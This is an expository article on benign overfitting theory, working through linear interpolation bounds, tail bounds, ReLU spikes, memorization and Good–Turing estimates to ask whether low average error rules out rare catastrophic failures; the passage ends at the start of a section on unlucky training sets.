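# Does benign overfitting theory say anything about rare catastrophic behavior?

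## What benign overfitting theory proves, and five ways a failure can be rare

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits its training data exactly, including the errors, and still predicts new data almost as well as any model could. Textbooks long treated an exact fit to noisy data as a sign that a model would predict badly. Large neural networks made such fits routine, and since about 2017 statisticians have been working out when they are harmless.

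"Harm" in this work means harm to average error. Rare catastrophic behavior is severe failure on so few inputs that average error barely changes, as when an AI system answers a billion questions and gives disastrous answers to ten of them. A theorem about average error might still limit such failures if its assumptions are strong enough. Whether it does depends on what exactly is rare, and on details of the theorem that a slogan like "overfitting is harmless" leaves out.

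### Networks that memorize noise and still predict

Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, including label noise. Label noise is the part of the training labels that the inputs do not determine, as when two patients have identical scans and only one falls ill, or labels that are wrong, as when someone labels a photograph of a cat "dog". Memorizing this noise cannot help a model with new inputs.

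In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed how easily neural networks memorize. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, with a random one. Inception, an image classifier with about 1.6 million adjustable parameters, fitted all the random labels but classified only 9.78% of the test pictures correctly, about what guessing would achieve. They then trained the same network on the true labels, with no penalty or other device to keep it simple. It again fitted every training example, but it classified 85.75% of the test pictures correctly.

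They also gave random labels to only some of the pictures. The network still fitted all of them, and its test error rose gradually with the share of random labels. It was memorizing the noise while still learning from the remaining signal.

Classical learning theory explains good prediction by limits on what a model can fit. If a class of models is too rigid to fit random labels, then a close fit to real labels is evidence that the model has learned something. Inception is plainly not too rigid. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, lay out why the classical approach gets stuck on noisy data. Say that noise makes 10% of the labels unpredictable for any model. An interpolating model has a training error of zero and a true error of at least 10%, so the gap between the two is at least 10% however much data arrives. A guarantee that works by shrinking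 this gap toward zero cannot apply. (They also prefer the name "benign interpolation", because "overfitting" already suggests bad predictions. Most of the mathematical papers keep the older name.)

Benign overfitting is often discussed alongside "double descent", a curve described in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). As a model grows, its test error falls, rises to a peak near the size at which the model can first fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. The peak has a rigorous explanation in linear models, but the explanation is less settled for deep networks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that the curve generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models. Double descent describes how average error changes with model size, whereas benign overfitting concerns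 how close that error gets to the best possible once the model fits its training data exactly.

### The linear model

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) studies perhaps the simplest setting in which the puzzle arises. Each input is a mean-zero vector $x$, possibly very high-dimensional. The label $y$ is a linear function of the input, $x^\top\theta^*$, plus noise, where $\theta^*$ is the vector of true weights. The training data consist of $n$ such pairs. With more dimensions than examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data exactly, so the theory has to specify which one is used.

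It picks the minimum-norm interpolator: of all linear rules that fit the training data exactly, the one with the smallest weight vector. If $X$ is the matrix whose rows are the training inputs and $\mathbf{y}$ the list of labels, this is

$$\hat\theta = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}\mathbf{y}.$$

The choice has a practical motive. *Benign Overfitting in Linear and Nonlinear Settings* (Bartlett, 2022) notes that gradient-based training that starts from zero weights converges to exactly this solution, even though the training objective doesn't explicitly favor a small weight vector.

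The yardstick is standard risk (also called excess risk): the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the best possible prediction, on new inputs from the training distribution. For linear rules it has a compact form,

$$R(\hat\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\left(x^\top\hat\theta - x^\top\theta^*\right)^2\right] = (\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\,\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how much the data vary in each direction. A mistake in the weight along some direction costs the square of the mistake times the variance of the data in that direction. Along weak directions, where the data vary little, even a large mistake is cheap.

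Most of the theory builds on that fact. An interpolating rule has to reproduce $n$ noisy labels, so its weights must absorb the noise. If the noise ends up in the strong directions, predictions suffer. But when there are far more weak directions than training examples, each training input has its own pattern of weak coordinates, nearly perpendicular to the others. The minimum-norm rule can correct its prediction at one training input by adding a little weight along that input's pattern, spread thinly over all the weak directions. A new input hardly overlaps with any of these patterns, so the corrections barely change the prediction there.

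To turn this into a theorem, Bartlett and colleagues need a count of the weak directions that takes account of how evenly the variance is spread among them. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances along the principal directions of the data (the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$). Set aside the $k$ strongest directions, and let $s_k$ be the sum of the remaining variances and $q_k$ the sum of their squares. The two effective ranks are

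$$r_k = \frac{s_k}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{s_k^2}{q_k}.$$

Both numbers equal the number of remaining directions if all the remaining variances are equal, and both are close to 1 if one variance is much larger than the rest combined. The smaller number, $r_k$, determines where the "strong" directions end and the "weak" ones begin. The cutoff $k^*$ is the smallest $k$ for which $r_k \ge bn$, where $b$ is a constant.

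The main theorem then runs as follows. If $k^*$ is larger than a certain fixed fraction of $n$, the expected standard risk stays above a constant multiple of the noise variance. Otherwise, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set,

$$R(\hat\theta) \le c\,\big(A + \sigma_y^2\,N\,\log(1/\delta)\big),$$

where

$$A = \lambda_1\|\theta^*\|^2 \max\left\{\sqrt{\tfrac{r_0}{n}},\ \tfrac{r_0}{n},\ \sqrt{\tfrac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right\} \qquad\text{and}\qquad N = \frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}.$$

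Here $c$ is a constant and $\sigma_y^2$ measures the spread of the noise. The first term is the error from observing the true weights only through a finite sample. The second is the error from fitting noise, and it has two parts. $k^*/n$ is the usual error from estimating $k^*$ weights from $n$ examples, and $n/R_{k^*}$ is the error contributed by the weak directions. A matching lower bound on the expected risk shows that this noise term is tight up to constants. The theorem also requires $\log(1/\delta) < n/c$, so the confidence cannot be arbitrarily close to 1 for a given sample size.

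A sequence of problems with growing $n$ is benign when three ratios all go to zero:

$$\frac{r_0}{n}\to 0, \qquad \frac{k^*}{n}\to 0, \qquad \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\to 0.$$

The total variance of the inputs, divided by the largest variance, has to be small compared with $n$. The strong directions have to be few compared with $n$, and the weak directions have to outnumber $n$ by a factor that keeps growing as $n$ does. These requirements are hard to meet together, because many weak directions of similar size tend to add up to a large total variance. For data in an infinite-dimensional space with a fixed covariance, only a very narrow range of covariances meets all three. Among variances of the form $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, for example, only $\alpha = 1$ with $\beta > 1$ is benign. The conditions are much easier to meet in a space of finite dimension that grows faster than $n$, where a few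 strong directions plus a small, equal variance in every other direction are enough.

### How far the theorem reaches

The result assumes that, after a rotation and rescaling, the inputs' components are independent and sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme values are at least about as rare as under a bell curve. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't apply directly to neural networks, even very wide ones that behave almost like linear models, because the independence assumption fails there.

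Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, replaced independence with a milder condition and made the first term in the bound much sharper. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, studied other ways of measuring the size of the "smallest weight vector", which matters in practice because popular optimizers such as Adam favor other measures. They found benign overfitting for every $\ell_p$ norm with $p$ above 1, under conditions much like the original ones. For $p=1$, the sum of absolute weights, benign overfitting can fail. With inputs made of scaled random signs and suitable noise, the standard risk grows in proportion to $\log n$ with constant probability.

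A general preference for smooth functions does not make interpolation harmless either. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) proves that in a wide range of smoothness classes, every interpolating function that is nearly as smooth as possible has a standard risk that stays bounded away from zero, however much noisy data it is fitted to. So interpolation is harmless only when the data and the training method supply the right geometry, and even then small changes in the geometry can make it harmful. In *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026) constructed pairs of covariance matrices that become indistinguishable by the usual matrix distances as $n$ grows, yet the added risk from fitting noise vanishes under one and settles at about 17% of the noise variance under the other. This can happen because the tiny variances determine where the noise goes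 but barely affect the usual distances. By contrast, adding $k$ new strong directions makes little difference, however strong they are, as long as $k$ is small compared with $n$.

### One example in numbers

In one example, the training set has 1,000 points with normally distributed inputs. The inputs have one strong direction, with variance 1 and true weight 1, and a million weak directions, each with variance 0.00001 and true weight 0. The noise has variance 1. A rule that always predicts zero would have a standard risk of 1.

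The ranks come first. The weak variances sum to 10. With nothing set aside, $r_0 = 11$, far too small beside 1,000. With the strong direction set aside, $r_1$ and $R_1$ both equal 1,000,000, because the weak variances are all equal. So $k^* = 1$, and the noise term is

$$\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}+\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.002.$$

Since the theorem leaves its constants unspecified, this gives only the order of magnitude. (The original first term is also very loose here, at about 0.1 before constants. Tsigler and Bartlett's version reduces it to 0.0001.) A direct calculation gives the actual number and shows where the noise is.

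The weak part of each training input has a squared length of about 10. The weak parts of two different inputs have an inner product of only about 0.01 in size, because it is a sum of a million small products whose random signs make them nearly cancel. The 1,000 training inputs are therefore almost perpendicular in the weak directions. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) show in *Deep learning* that, as a result, the strong direction gets almost the same weight as it would under ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the size of the weights that keeps it from fitting the data exactly. The weak directions act as the penalty, and its strength is their summed variance, 10. With 1,000 points, this shrinks the strong weight from 1 to about 0.99, and the noise moves it by another 0.03 or so in either direction. The shrinkage adds about 0.0001 to the squared error, and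 the noise adds about 0.001.

Each training label now differs from the strong direction's prediction by roughly its own noise, of typical size 1, and the weak directions must make up the whole difference. The smallest weights that do so are approximately the sum of the 1,000 weak parts, each multiplied by its noise value and divided by 10. The squared length of that sum is about $1{,}000 \times 10 \times (1/10)^2 = 100$, so the noise stored in the weights has a norm of about 10. Barzilai and Shamir's general estimate for this norm, $\sqrt{n}$ times the noise level divided by the square root of the summed weak variance, also gives 10.

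For standard risk, multiplying the squared length, 100, by the weak variance, 0.00001, gives 0.001. The total is $0.0001 + 0.001 + 0.001$, or about 0.002. The near-exact risk formula that Imanov and colleagues use gives 0.0021 for the same inputs.

The fitted rule therefore includes a pure-noise component ten times as long as the true weight vector, yet on average it predicts almost perfectly. Bartlett describes such a rule as a sum $\hat f = \hat f_0 + \Delta$, where $\hat f_0$ is a simple part that predicts and $\Delta$ is a spiky part that memorizes. In the example, $\hat f_0$ is the strong direction and $\Delta$ is everything else. At a training input, $\Delta$ equals the full noise in the label, about 1. At a fresh input, it is the sum of 1,000 slight overlaps, which mostly cancel and leave about 0.03.

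The example also shows how delicate the conditions are. If the total weak variance stays at 10 but is concentrated in 2,000 directions of variance 0.005 each, no direction's variance changes by more than 0.005, while the largest variance is 1. Yet $n/R_{k^*}$ becomes one half, and the same risk formula gives a standard risk of about 1, no better than always predicting zero. There are now too few weak directions for the training inputs to be nearly orthogonal to each other within them.

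### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) divides overfitting into three types, one of them benign, based on what happens to average error as training data grows without limit.

| Overfitting | Average error in regression | Average error in classification with K classes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Approaches the best possible | Approaches the best possible | Averaging nearby labels with a weight that becomes infinite at each training point |
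| Tempered | Settles at a finite level above the best possible | Settles between the best possible and guessing | Copying the label of the nearest training example |
| Catastrophic | Grows without limit | Reaches that of uniform guessing, 1 − 1/K | In regression, fitting a polynomial with as many terms as data points |

Copying the nearest label illustrates the middle row. When labels are noisy, this rule copies the noise along with the signal, and more data only brings a closer neighbor with noise of its own. The error therefore stays bounded but never reaches the optimum. Mallinar and colleagues show that kernel regression, a flexible relative of linear regression, behaves this way when its variances $\lambda_i$ fall off as a power law, proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ above 1. Fitting the noise then adds $\alpha - 1$ times the noise variance to the average error, and more data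 does not remove it. In their experiments, ordinary neural networks trained to an exact fit are also tempered. They reconcile this with the benign theorems by noting that most of those theorems let the dimension grow faster than the amount of data, whereas in a real task the dimension stays fixed as the data grows.

Here, "catastrophic" describes average error, not harm. A ten-way image classifier that guesses at random overfits catastrophically but may endanger nobody. A model with excellent average error can still fail terribly on occasion. An error of 1,000 on one input in a billion adds $1{,}000^2/1{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 0.001$ to the standard risk, so a model with the example's risk of 0.002 could make such an error. The definition of benign overfitting does not exclude such a model, though the further assumptions about the inputs and the form of the model might.

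### Five meanings of "rare"

A fitted linear rule has error $e(x) = x^\top(\hat\theta - \theta^*)$ on input $x$. Standard risk is the average of $e(x)^2$ over new inputs. The "tail" of a model's errors can mean at least five things, most of which change a different part of that expression.

1. Large errors on rare inputs from the same distribution. Training is over, the weights no longer change, and inputs keep arriving from the distribution that produced the training data. Standard risk gives the mean of $e(x)^2$. The question is how far individual values stray above it. In the worked example a typical error is about 0.045, and one would like to know how often a new input produces an error of 1, or of 10.

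2. Unlucky training sets. The weights $\hat\theta$ depend on which examples happened to land in the training data. The theorem's bound holds with probability $1-\delta$, and in the remaining cases the whole fitted rule may be poor, on everyday inputs as much as on strange ones. A developer who trains one model gets one draw.

3. Deliberately perturbed inputs. Somebody who knows the model changes $x$ slightly, within a fixed small distance, so as to make the error as large as possible. Adversarial risk is the average error under such changes. Chance plays no part in choosing them, and the altered inputs may be ones that the training distribution would practically never produce. For a linear rule the plain length of $\hat\theta-\theta^*$ matters here, without the discount that $\Sigma$ applies, so the stored noise of norm 10 counts in full.

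4. Inputs from a new distribution. Under covariate shift, the inputs come from a new distribution while the correct answer for each input stays the same. The covariance of the new inputs then takes the place of $\Sigma$ in the risk formula. A direction that was weak in training need not be weak any longer, and the formula charges for the noise in it accordingly.

5. Rare outputs of a model that samples its answers. A language model usually draws its answer at random, so one and the same prompt can yield a harmless answer 999 times and a harmful one the next time. The elicitation probability is the chance that a given prompt makes the model produce a given behavior. Nothing in the linear theory corresponds to it, since $x^\top\hat\theta$ is a single number and comes out the same every time. In actual use this rarity multiplies with the rarity of the prompt: if one query in a million contains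 a certain request, and the model answers it harmfully one time in a thousand, the failure turns up about once in a billion queries.

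## Theory: large errors on rare inputs from the same distribution

Standard risk, $R$, is the average of the squared error $e(x)^2$ over new inputs, so a model with low risk can still make large errors on rare inputs. How tightly we can bound those errors depends on what else we know about the model and the inputs.

### What an average allows by itself

If one knows only $R$, the tool to use is Markov's inequality. It holds for any quantity that cannot be negative: the chance that the quantity reaches some level is at most its average divided by that level. For the squared error this means

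$$P\big(|e(x)| \ge t\big) \le \frac{R}{t^2}.$$

With $R = 0.0001$, a typical error is about 0.01. The chance of an error of 1 or more is then at most one in 10,000, so a billion inputs could include 100,000 such errors. Errors of 10 or more could still occur 1,000 times.

This bound is the best possible without further assumptions. A model that is perfect except on a set of inputs with probability 0.0001, where it is off by exactly 1, has a standard risk of 0.0001 and fails about 100,000 times in a billion inputs.

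A model that overfits benignly can still make large errors on rare inputs. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over an interval and every training label is off by plus or minus 1. The model gives the correct answer everywhere except in a tiny patch around each training input, where it copies the noisy label, so it interpolates the training data. If the patches together cover one ten-thousandth of the interval, the model attains Markov's bound exactly. If the patches shrink fast enough as the data grow, the standard risk goes to zero and the overfitting is benign, but the errors that remain are as large as before. If one label had been off by 1,000, the model would be off by 1,000 throughout the patch around it.

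Reducing $R$ helps, but slowly. To bring Markov's bound down to one error of size 1 per billion inputs, $R$ must fall to one billionth. In a linear problem with a single strong direction and noise of variance 1, estimating that direction's weight alone adds about $1/n$ to the risk, so reaching that $R$ would take around a billion training examples.

### What linearity and light tails add

The linear theory implies far more than Markov's bound, because its assumptions describe the whole distribution of the inputs. Write the error as $e(x) = x^\top w$, where $w = \hat\theta - \theta^*$ is the mistake in the weights. Bartlett and colleagues, whose theorem bounds only the average, assume that a rotation and rescaling turns $x$ into a vector $z$ of independent sub-Gaussian components. In symbols, there is a constant $\sigma_x$ such that for every vector $u$

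$$\mathbb{E}\left[\exp(u^\top z)\right] \le \exp\left(\sigma_x^2\|u\|^2/2\right).$$

For a bell curve $\sigma_x = 1$. It is larger when the components occasionally take extreme values.

The error on a new input is a weighted sum of the components of $z$, and the squared length of the weights in that sum is $w^\top\Sigma w$, which is $R$ itself. So for every positive number $s$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\exp(s\,e(x))\right] \le \exp\left(\sigma_x^2 s^2 R/2\right).$$

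Markov's inequality works for $\exp(s\,e(x))$ as well as for the squared error. It gives

$$P\big(e(x) \ge t\big) \le \exp\left(-st + \sigma_x^2 s^2 R/2\right),$$

and the right side is smallest at $s = t/(\sigma_x^2 R)$. Errors in the negative direction obey the same bound, which brings in a factor of 2:

$$P\big(|e(x)| \ge t\big) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{2\sigma_x^2 R}\right).$$

With $R = 0.0001$, $\sigma_x = 1$ and $t = 1$, this is about $10^{-2171}$, which is too small for such a failure ever to occur. In the worked example with 1,000 training points and a million weak directions, $R$ was about 0.002, and the bound implies that errors larger than about 0.29 occur at most once in a billion inputs.

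This safety requires only that the error is a linear function of the input and that the inputs have light tails. The derivation doesn't use the fact that the rule interpolates or that $R$ is small, so the safety isn't due to benign overfitting. The same derivation works for any fixed weight vector, including one from ridge regression or a rule that always predicts zero.

The strength of the exponential bound depends heavily on $\sigma_x$. The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues holds for any fixed $\sigma_x$, with constants that depend on it. With $\sigma_x = 10$ and $R = 0.002$, the exponential bound on the probability of an error of at least 1 is 0.16, which is weaker than the 0.002 from Markov's inequality.

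Other results show more clearly that overfitting can be benign without light-tailed inputs. Lecué and Shang (2022), in *A geometrical viewpoint on the benign overfitting property*, proved that the minimum-norm interpolator reaches the same error rate as with Gaussian inputs under a much weaker condition. Sub-Gaussian inputs have controlled moments (averages of powers) of every order, but this proof requires control only up to an order of about $\log n$, which is roughly 7 for 1,000 examples. It also requires slightly more than four moments of the noise. Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, extended the analysis to every $\ell_q$ norm with $q$ strictly between 1 and infinity, under mild moment assumptions.

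The shape of the input distribution can still matter for other norms. Barzilai and Shamir stress that, for the $\ell_1$ norm, benign overfitting can depend on whether the inputs are Gaussian.

Light tails do not make overfitting benign either. If the weak variance in the worked example is concentrated in 2,000 directions instead of a million, the inputs are still normally distributed, but the standard risk is about 1. The exponential bound still holds, but with $R = 1$ it does not rule out even frequent errors of size 1.

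The table compares three bounds for a linear rule with $R = 0.0001$. The bound in the middle column is $216R^3/t^6$. It uses only the sixth power of the error and assumes Lecué and Shang's condition, with the constant set to a value for which a normal distribution satisfies the condition.

| Error of at least | Markov's bound: failures per billion | Sixth-power bound: failures per billion | Sub-Gaussian bound, σₓ = 1: failures per billion |
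|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40,000,000 | 14,000,000 | 7,500 |
| 0.1 | 10,000,000 | 216,000 | Less than one trillionth |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.2 | Practically zero |

Even the weaker condition gives a much better bound than Markov's for large errors, but the improvement again comes from assumptions about the inputs.

When that assumption fails, a linear rule can produce rare large errors as well. Take the worked example and let one input in a million arrive with all its components multiplied by 1,000. A training set of 1,000 points will almost certainly contain no such input, so the fitted rule is the same as before. The standard risk only doubles, to about 0.004. On the enlarged inputs, however, a typical error is about 45. (The true answers there are also 1,000 times larger than usual, so whether an error of 45 is a disaster depends on the use.)

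### Spikes in a one-dimensional network

When the average error is small, a linear rule can be badly wrong only on extreme inputs, but a neural network can also be badly wrong on ordinary ones. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023) analyzed about the simplest network that shows this difference in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*.

The inputs are single numbers, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each label is a true value plus noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs zero on one side of a threshold and a straight slope on the other, so the whole network computes a chain of straight segments joined at kinks. The number of units has no limit. Of all the networks that fit the training data exactly, the learning rule picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. (A straight line added to the output is exempt from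 the count, which simplifies the mathematics and changes little.)

A simpler rule connects neighboring training points with straight lines. Between two neighbors, its prediction lies between their labels, so its error stays close to the size of the noise. Joshi and colleagues prove that this rule is tempered whichever power of the error one averages.

The minimum-norm network is almost the same as the connect-the-dots curve, but it has fewer kinks. Where the connect-the-dots curve bends the same way at two neighboring points, the network can replace the two bends with one by extending the segments to the left and right of the pair until they meet between the two points. The spike occurs when they meet far above or far below both labels, as they may.

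Its height depends on the spacing of four neighboring training inputs. Call the three gaps between them $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_3$. The labels of the left pair differ by about the noise level, so the line through them has a slope of about $1/\ell_1$ in units of the noise. The line through the right pair has a slope of about $1/\ell_3$. For an upward spike, the prediction in the middle gap follows whichever line is lower, so

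$$\text{height} \approx \frac{\ell_2}{\max(\ell_1,\ell_3)}.$$

A tall spike therefore needs two tight pairs of training points with a wider gap between them.

With 1,000 training inputs, for example, the average gap is 0.001. Suppose the middle gap has this width and the two inputs in each pair are 0.00001 apart. Suppose also that the labels within each pair differ by 1, in the directions that make the lines converge. Both lines then have a slope of 100,000, and they meet 50 units above the inner labels. One new input in a thousand falls in that gap. The spike adds about 0.025 to the average absolute error but about 0.83 to the average squared error.

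The same contrast decides whether the overfitting is tempered or catastrophic. Consider the average of $|e(x)|^p$ for some exponent $p$. The chance that a given gap is shorter than a small fraction $s$ of the average gap is about $s$, so the chance that both outer gaps are that short is about $s^2$. Spikes of height $h$ or more thus occur with a frequency of about $1/h^2$, and their contribution to the average behaves like

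$$\int_1^\infty h^p \cdot h^{-3}\,dh,$$

which is finite only if $p$ is below 2. Joshi and colleagues prove the corresponding theorems. For $p$ from 1 up to 2, the error settles at a constant multiple of the noise, and the constant grows like $1/(2-p)$. From $p = 2$ upward, it exceeds any given level with a probability that approaches 1 as the data grow. More data makes matters worse because it creates more gaps, and with them more chances of an exceptionally tall spike.

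So the same fitted network's overfitting is tempered when measured by mean absolute error and catastrophic when measured by mean squared error. Errors ten times as large are only about a hundred times as rare. This is the $1/t^2$ rate in Markov's bound, and here it arises from an ordinary learning rule with uniformly distributed inputs and Gaussian noise.

Averaged over training sets, the error is infinite even for $p$ below 2, because of what happens at the two ends of the interval. To the left of the first training input, for example, the network continues the line through the first two points, which can be extremely steep if these points are very close together. The average absolute error in this end piece is roughly $\ell_0^2/\ell_1$, where $\ell_0$ is the distance from 0 to the first input and $\ell_1$ is the gap between the first and second inputs. Gaps near zero are common enough that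 the average of $1/\ell_1$ is infinite. Most training sets have no such gap, so the error is moderate with high probability even though its expectation is infinite. Joshi and colleagues point out that the definitions of Mallinar and colleagues use the expectation, so the network would count as catastrophic under them even for absolute error.

The effect disappears when the training inputs are evenly spaced. All gaps are then equal, so a spike can at most double the height of the curve, and the overfitting is tempered for every exponent, both with high probability and in expectation. The catastrophe therefore requires both label noise and the uneven gaps that random spacing produces. Classification also hides the effect, because only the sign of the output counts. Joshi and colleagues cite a parallel study by Kornowski and colleagues, who found tempered overfitting when the same kind of network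 is used as a classifier.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to large networks. The theorems assume one-dimensional inputs and the exact minimum-norm solution that fits noisy numerical targets perfectly. According to earlier work that Joshi and colleagues cite, spikes do appear in wide, shallow networks trained by gradient descent. In the setting Joshi and colleagues study, a learning rule that balances the fit against the size of the weights, instead of requiring a perfect fit, avoids the problem, and its error approaches the best possible.

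### Common errors in more dimensions

*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, by Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, gives a lower bound on average error that also covers inputs of more than one dimension and does not assume a neural network. The bound applies to interpolating functions that are nearly as smooth as possible, meaning that their Sobolev norm, a measure of roughness based on derivatives up to some order $k$, is within a constant factor $\gamma$ of the smallest possible.

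With $n$ training points in $d$ dimensions, a fixed share of the points have noisy labels and lie at least about $n^{-1/d}$ from their nearest neighbor. An interpolating function must pass through these noisy labels. If it is nearly as smooth as possible, it can't return to the true function quickly, so it is wrong throughout a small ball around each of these points. Each ball has a radius proportional to $n^{-1/d}$ and therefore a volume proportional to $1/n$. The number of balls is proportional to $n$, so together they fill a constant share of the input space.

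Unlike the tall spikes, these failures are common, and the proof guarantees only that they are moderate in size. The theorem is therefore not evidence of rare catastrophic errors. It is relevant because in a fixed dimension $R$ may never approach zero, in which case Markov's bound on large errors stops improving with more data.

Allowing a rougher function weakens the result. The lower bound on the error is proportional to $\gamma^{-pd/(kp-d)}$, where $p$ is the power at which the norm measures the derivatives. For three-dimensional inputs ($d = 3$), with $k = 2$ and $p = 2$, the exponent is $-6$, so allowing twice the minimum norm makes the bound 64 times smaller. This fits the patch example, where the average error vanishes because the patches keep getting narrower, which makes the function rougher. The theorem also assumes that $k$ lies between $d/p$ and $1.5d/p$, that the input density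 is bounded above and below, and that extreme labels are rare.

Karhadkar and colleagues suggest that with plenty of data, stopping training before the model fits the data exactly may give better predictions. But there is a serious argument for fitting the unusual examples to improve predictions on rare kinds of input.

### When memorizing one example helps

Feldman (2019) observes in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that image and text data contain many rare kinds of input, such as photographs of unusual bird species, or of birds seen from unusual angles or half hidden in leaves. Feldman treats the data as a mixture of many types, with a long tail of rare ones. For many types, a model can't work out the right label until it has seen an example.

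A type of input that appears exactly once among $n$ training examples might be an outlier that will almost never appear again. It might also make up about $1/n$ of all inputs, in which case learning its label will help on many new inputs. One example isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so a model can only learn the many useful single examples by memorizing the outliers too.

Feldman turns this into an inequality. In the version without label noise, a learning algorithm's expected error satisfies

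$$\text{error} \ge \text{best achievable error} + \tau_1 \times \mathbb{E}[\text{number of once-seen examples it gets wrong}],$$

where $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a type given that it appeared exactly once. One numerical example has 50,000 training examples from 50,000 types, with the $i$-th most common type appearing in proportion to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their type, and each of these that the model fails to fit costs at least $0.47/n$ in error. With ten equally common labels, the best achievable error is about 15%, and a model that fits none of the once-seen examples does about 7 percentage points worse.

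The argument extends to noisy labels as long as the observed label is more likely to be correct than any other label. It does not justify memorizing a wrong label for a common type, since the other examples of that type show the right answer. The benefit also depends on the shape of the tail. If no types have frequencies near $1/n$, failing to memorize the once-seen examples adds almost no error.

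Feldman makes a stronger claim than benign overfitting theory does. The benign overfitting theorems show that fitting noise can be harmless, often in problems where a rule that does not interpolate would do just as well. In Feldman's model, a learner that does not fit odd examples makes more mistakes on rare inputs. Regularizing a model heavily to remove spikes might therefore reduce its accuracy on unusual cases.

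Experiments support part of this. Feldman cites differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect the model and so prevents it from memorizing individual labels. In one study, this method lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographed house numbers. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found that removing certain memorized training images made a model fail on similar, equally unusual test images. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports similar support from language tasks. It also notes that memorizing can hurt when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how well the theoretical settings match typical datasets.

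The argument is quite limited as evidence about catastrophic failure, though. Feldman's measure counts every mistake equally, however severe, and memorizing an example can help only with types that appear in the training data.

### Inputs of a type never seen in training

The size of the gap is measurable. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the types seen exactly once to estimate the total probability of all types never seen. If $K_1$ is the number of types that appear once among $n$ examples, the estimate is

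$$\widehat{M} = \frac{K_1}{n}.$$

We can estimate the chance that the next input will be of a new type by removing one training example at a time and checking whether its type still appears among the rest. The type is missing exactly when the removed example was the only one of its type, so the estimate is the share of training examples whose type appears only once.

In Feldman's numerical example that share is 17%, so about 17% of new inputs belong to types that the model has never seen. The best possible learner has memorized every type it has seen, so it makes mistakes only on the unseen types, where it has to guess. With ten equally common labels, a guess is wrong 90% of the time, so the learner's total error is 90% of 17%, or about 15%. With two labels, a guess is wrong half the time, and the total error is 8.5%. Both figures match Feldman's. A direct calculation for the same 50,000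 types shows that ten times as much training data would still leave about 2.4% of new inputs in unseen types.

The estimate also needs assumptions about the distribution. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that for some distributions, its relative accuracy does not improve with more data. Long tails are a favorable case, since *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that the estimate achieves close to the best possible rate for power-law frequencies. But it is of little use for assessing any single very rare type. A type that makes up a billionth of all inputs has a 99.995% chance of being absent from 50,000 examples, and the estimate does not measure how badly the model would fail on it.

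*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, shows that the same count, here the share of facts seen once in training, can give a lower limit on how often a language model makes up facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to prompts and to models that may answer "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model, one that has had only its initial training on text, to invent birthdays at least 20% of the time. The limit applies when the facts are arbitrary, with no pattern to learn, and the model's probabilities are reasonably calibrated. It does not apply to a model that always declines to answer.

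Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, weaken the assumptions. One of the original bounds gives no information once the training data are large enough, which left open whether more data could solve the problem. They show that more data alone cannot solve it, as long as the model gives some probability to statements outside its training data. Their framework treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, an assumption that fits facts like birthdays much better than it fits arithmetic.

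When the data follow a pattern, a model need not fail on inputs it has not seen. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples can help a model with new combinations of them. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the Good–Turing estimate to continuous inputs by counting the training points that have no other training point within a chosen distance. In the linear example with a million weak directions, any two inputs are at least about 4.5 apart. At a distance of 4, every training point is isolated, so the estimate is that 100% of new inputs have no training point within that distance. The fitted rule still predicts them with a typical error of 0.045, because both the rule and the true relationship are linear.

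## Theory: unlucky training sets

If a developer collects another 1,000 examples from the same source and trains again, the fitted weights change, and the standard risk $R$ changes with them. A method that does well on nearly all training sets may still do terribly on a few.

### What the confidence level covers

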